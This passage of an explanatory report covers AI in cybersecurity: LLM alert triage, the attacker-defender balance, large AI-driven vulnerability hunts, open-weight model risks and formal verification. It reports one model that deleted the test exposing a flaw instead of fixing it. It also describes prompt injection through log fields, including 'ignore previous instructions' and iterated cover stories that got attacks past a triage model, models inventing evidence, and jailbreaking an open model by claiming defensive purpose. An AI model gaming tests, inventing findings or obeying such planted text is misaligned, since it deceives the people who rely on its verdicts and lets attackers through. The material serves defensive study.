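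Small specialized models still have practical advantages. They can run on a company's own machines, which keeps its logs in-house, and they are fast enough for jobs like EdgeOne's. However, they can cost more. Canale's fine-tuned model answered in under a second, compared with about seven seconds for Gemini 4, but reserving a graphics chip for two days cost about $190. The calls to Gemini cost about $2, because the system needed only about 80 a day.

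### Invented findings and hidden instructions

Large models sometimes invent evidence. NSFOCUS found that DeepSeek-R1 could make up signs of an attack or treat a harmless request as malicious. A simple safeguard is to make the model cite the log entries it relied on and have ordinary software check that they exist. In Canale's test, no model cited an event that was missing from the evidence. This check can't catch a model that cites a real event but misinterprets it.

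Attackers can also hide instructions to the model in logs, which contain text that outsiders choose, such as the name of a program or the reason given for an access request. Canale tried phrases like "ignore previous instructions". These phrases changed the verdict in one case for the smaller of two Gemini models and in none for Gemini 4.

Plausible excuses worked much better. Canale had an AI attacker invent cover stories, see the verdict and try again. One cover story described a debugging program as "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (the SRE team keeps a company's services running). Among attacks that the smaller model had originally caught, 22 percent got through on the first attempt and 56 percent within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, 17 percent got through on the first attempt, and the figure was the same after four. A filter that looks for malicious instructions,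 like the one in Tencent's firewall, may not help, because a cover story contains no instruction.

Canale's main safeguard was to limit what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent high-risk alerts to people regardless of the model's verdict, and let it close others only when its confidence was very high. In the first three simulated networks, these rules sent 80 percent of the detected attacks to analysts, and Gemini 4 kept none of the rest from them. The attacker with cover stories also failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. In three new networks, however, Gemini 4 kept four attacks from analysts even without cover stories. Checking cover stories against records that outsiders can't edit, such as the list of approved repairs, might catch some of those that still get through.

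## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI helps both attackers and defenders, so the disagreement is about whose gain is larger and how long it will last.

### Three views

Zhao Zhiguo, a senior adviser at the Internet Society of China, thinks attackers gain more. At a Beijing conference in June 2025, Zhao said that AI "further deepens the asymmetry between attackers and defenders", according to China Daily (2025). Zhao probably meant that an attacker needs to find only one of the many ways in that a defender has to close. A tool that makes attempts easy then helps the attacker more.

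Defenders' AI can also become a target. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in the Chinese Academy of Sciences paper on AI for cybersecurity that AI agents need extensive permissions to defend systems such as power grids. An attacker who gets a malicious add-on or hidden instruction into an agent can use those permissions.

Zhao still recommended using AI throughout the country's security systems. Someone who believes that attackers are pulling ahead can therefore accept the conclusion of the argument attributed to Ding Ke, and may even consider it more urgent.

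Symantec's researchers argued in late 2025 that defenders were well ahead. In *Black Hat Europe 2025*, a write-up of their conference talk, they credited defenders' experience and knowledge, including almost 30 years of machine learning work at Symantec and its sister company Carbon Black. Security companies can train on records of huge numbers of past attacks, and criminals have nothing comparable. A company can also search its own code and logs freely, whereas an intruder has to explore the network without being noticed.

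The researchers' main example was a model, part of a product Symantec sells, that predicts an attacker's next four steps. They said it had made accurate predictions in 80 percent of real incidents but didn't explain what counted as accurate. They also conceded that "all of the ingredients" for a wave of AI-made zero-day attacks were in place.

Elie Bursztein, a security researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a third view at a 2024 conference. In *How Large Models Are Reshaping the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Bursztein, 2024), he argued that AI was making attacks easier but also greatly scaling up defense, and would return the advantage to defenders. Some defensive uses already worked. For example, staff who started from an AI draft wrote incident summaries 51 percent faster.

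But models couldn't yet write working exploits, and one had correctly patched only 15 percent of a set of simple vulnerabilities. Some of its attempted fixes deleted the test that had revealed the flaw. Bursztein made the forecast before either side had the abilities that now matter most, so the 2024 results are weak evidence about which side gains more in 2026.

### The cost of a scam message

A hypothetical scam illustrates the disagreement. Each message costs $10 to write by hand and has a 1 percent chance of bringing in $500. That is $5 per message on average, so the scammer loses $5 on each one and has no reason to send it. If AI cuts the cost to $0.10, the scammer makes an average profit of $4.90 per message.

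If each message costs c dollars and a filter stops a share f of them, the average profit per message is 5(1 − f) − c dollars. As messages get cheaper, the filter has to stop a larger share of them to make the attack unprofitable.

| Cost per message | Share the filter must stop to make the scam unprofitable |
|---|---|
| $10 | None, since the scam already loses money |
| $0.10 | More than 98% |
| $0.03 | More than 99.4% |
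| $0.01 | More than 99.8% |

In Czybik and colleagues' phishing trial, the software cost roughly three cents per email. Zhao is in effect betting that the cost per message, c, will keep falling faster than filters improve. Symantec's researchers would reply that defenders have the data to raise f, the share of messages that filters stop. When filters already stop most messages, small improvements matter a great deal. If each message costs $0.10 to send, a filter that stops 95 percent leaves the scammer a profit of 15 cents per message, while one that stops 99 percent causes a loss of 5 cents.

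Other defenses reduce the share of messages the filter has to stop. If the victim's bank blocks 90 percent of the fraudulent payments, the filter only needs to stop more than 80 percent of the messages. This favors defenders who combine several ordinary measures over those who rely on one excellent model. The calculation applies less well to spies, who will spend thousands of dollars on the right victim.

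### Whether defenders patch flaws before attackers use them

With software flaws, the balance depends heavily on speed.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that the company did not release it to the public. About 50 organizations that maintain important software got access through a program called Project Glasswing. By May 22, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

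Fixing flaws proved much slower where volunteers maintain the code. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
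| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for reports immediately. Only 14 percent of the reported flaws had a known patch, but many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches. The average patch took two weeks, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code did better. Customers of another Anthropic tool, which used a weaker model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

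It is unclear how much of this was due to Mythos itself. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure exploit writing, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. The improvement in finding flaws was harder to judge, because Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

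An attacker needs a working exploit, whereas a defender can often fix a flaw without one. A jump in AI's ability to write exploits may therefore help attackers more than a jump in its ability to find flaws would. It still helps defenders somewhat, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and saves maintainers from chasing false reports.

The most encouraging case for defenders is curl, heavily checked software for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos found just one minor flaw. Perhaps well-checked code eventually runs out of flaws that current models can find.

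In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But as Quinn noted, the institute couldn't determine whether Mythos could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

Chinese companies have reported similar searches in less detail. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) describes work by Zhuque Lab, part of the company's Security Platform Department. Ding Ke has no documented involvement in the work. The lab's AI agents found 33 zero-days, 17 of them high-risk or critical, in software including the Linux kernel and OpenClaw, a framework for building AI agents. In one case, OpenClaw's developers had blocked a command that reveals a server's passwords and keys but missed another way to get them through an allowed tool.

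OpenClaw's developers fixed all 18 flaws that the lab found in their software, so finding flaws with AI can lead to repairs. The lab didn't report how many of its agents' findings were false or how long the patches took.

The security company 360 said in June 2026 that its Tulongfeng model had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026). The confirmed flaws are 3 percent of the total, which is an accuracy rate only if the government examined all of them. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability. His answer was to organize AI into something like a professional team instead of waiting for one brilliant model.

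Attackers have become faster too. The median time between a vulnerability's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, according to data from the security company Rapid7 reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*.

Those five days are better compared with the time customers take to install a patch than with the two weeks maintainers need to write one. The five days begin with publication, when a patch often already exists because the maintainers' two weeks usually begin with an earlier private report. Many companies need weeks or months to install the patch, according to Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, so attackers are often faster.

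AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret while maintainers work on the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the patch was public. Defenders' own discoveries can prompt attacks too. Researchers used AI to find the PHP flaws of October 2026, and attackers moved to exploit them within hours, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026).

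One large advantage for defenders is that attackers ignore most flaws. Attackers exploited barely 1 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in an article republished by longform.social (2026). A company that could identify the dangerous ones would have far less to patch.

But attackers had already used nearly a third of that year's 884 known exploited vulnerabilities by the day of disclosure, so faster patching would not have prevented those attacks. One of the consultants Alspach interviewed also warned that AI can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, which makes severity scores a less reliable guide to what to fix first.

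The number of disclosed vulnerabilities also keeps growing, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a substantial increase in the first half of the year. Google's researchers concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

Researchers could test whether attackers or defenders are ahead by following a large group of AI-found flaws and recording how many exposed machines had the patch when each flaw was first attacked. They could also scan the same code every year with stronger models. If each model finds fewer serious flaws than the last, defenders are using up a limited supply, but if the number stays the same, patching alone won't be enough.

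### How soon attackers get strong models

Glasswing gives its partners a head start, which is useful only if they fix their software before attackers get similar models. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, are the most worrying for defenders. An attacker can remove the safety controls and run the model privately, and the developer can't withdraw it.

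The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-source model called GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Two security companies found that it performed about as well as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. It cost roughly half as much to run. People on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get around its restrictions, in some cases just by claiming to protect their own company.

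However, the leading models in Axios's comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were weaker than Mythos. In results that Epoch AI collected, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 percent of a set of simulated attacks and Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent. The tests of GLM-5.2 that Axios described also didn't measure exploit writing, where Mythos stood out most. GLM-5.2 is therefore good evidence that open-weight models follow closely behind ordinary commercial ones, but not that attackers had a model like Mythos by June.

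Attackers who have a strong model also may not use it well. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios in June that many of the AI-made exploits and malware found in real attacks weren't very good, but the automated attack that Google reported in November suggests that some criminals have learned quickly.

Defenders can also download GLM-5.2, and one of the companies that tested it recommended it for security work. Its availability matters most to organizations without access to restricted models. Zhou Hongyi complained that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others", and a small European or African security team could reasonably say the same. Restricting a model protects people from its misuse, but it also leaves most defenders dependent on the few organizations with access to find and fix flaws for them.

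In April 2026 AI scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell met in London and signed a joint statement on these risks, published in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level attack abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to test powerful models before release and delay them where necessary, especially open-weight ones. The signatories' expertise gives the forecast some weight, but they didn't show how they arrived at one year.

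Researchers could measure the lag directly by running each new open-weight model on the difficult exploit-writing tests that separated Mythos from its rivals. A lag of a year would give most companies time to install patches for the flaws that restricted models had found, but three months would be too short. Investigators would also need to identify the models used in real attacks, since criminals may prefer a cheap, familiar model to the strongest one available.

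### Whether small organizations get the defenses

A large bank may become safer while a clinic with one part-time IT employee becomes easier to attack. The London signatories described basic defenses as "embryonic and unevenly deployed across jurisdictions", but this is an expert judgment about differences between countries, so it is weak evidence about small companies.

In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Glasswing, for a total of roughly 200. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The gap between these numbers overstates the problem, because most of the new partners provide infrastructure that many other organizations use. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A clinic without Mythos still benefits from a safer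 browser if it installs the updates. But updates won't protect old medical equipment that no longer receives them, or stop a receptionist from giving away a password.

Data on who has adopted AI defenses are scarce. Alspach interviewed security and consulting firms six months after the Mythos announcement, and one executive said progress "has significantly varied by organization". These firms mainly see customers who can afford their help, so small organizations may be doing worse than the interviews suggest.

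Help after an attack is also limited. Sygnia, an Israeli company that investigates break-ins, reached full capacity on October 29, 2026 and turned victims away, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Small victims probably suffer most from such shortages, because large companies often pay in advance for guaranteed help. The surge in attacks also overloaded ransomware gangs. AI may let criminals break into more companies than they have the staff to extort.

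Insurers could provide much better evidence, since they know which security measures their customers use and which customers make claims. They could compare break-in rates at small and large companies before and after each group adopted AI tools. If the gap widened, AI would mainly be protecting companies that were already well defended.

### Formal verification as a lasting gain

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. It has historically taken experts years of work, so few projects could do it. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had produced such proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

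The project built on fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can only show that the program handled the inputs someone tried. Claude converted existing fuzzing tests into mathematical statements and proved that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash or memory error. The proofs covered 239 test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs during the project, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

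Nobody has to read all 180 million lines of the proof, which would be impossible. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that a small, trusted program checks the proof and rejects it if any step is invalid. If the model writing the proof makes something up, it has to try again. Security teams have no such checker to catch a model that wrongly dismisses an alert.

A proof can also last longer than other defenses. A stronger model may find another flaw in code that has only been patched, but it can't find a memory error in code proven to have none. If developers verified the most widely used libraries, attackers would permanently lose some of their best targets.

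The existing proofs are much narrower than that. They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V chips, while most servers use other kinds, and they hold only if the mathematical model of the computer is accurate. A program that never crashes can still let the wrong person in. The zero-day Google reported in May 2026 was a mistake in the login rules, which a no-crash proof would not have caught.

Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. This goes beyond ruling out crashes, but most business software has no exact standard to check against. Developers must also update a proof whenever they change the code. Whether the gain lasts depends on maintainers updating the proofs year after year, and on whether anyone finds memory errors in the verified libraries when they run on ordinary machines.
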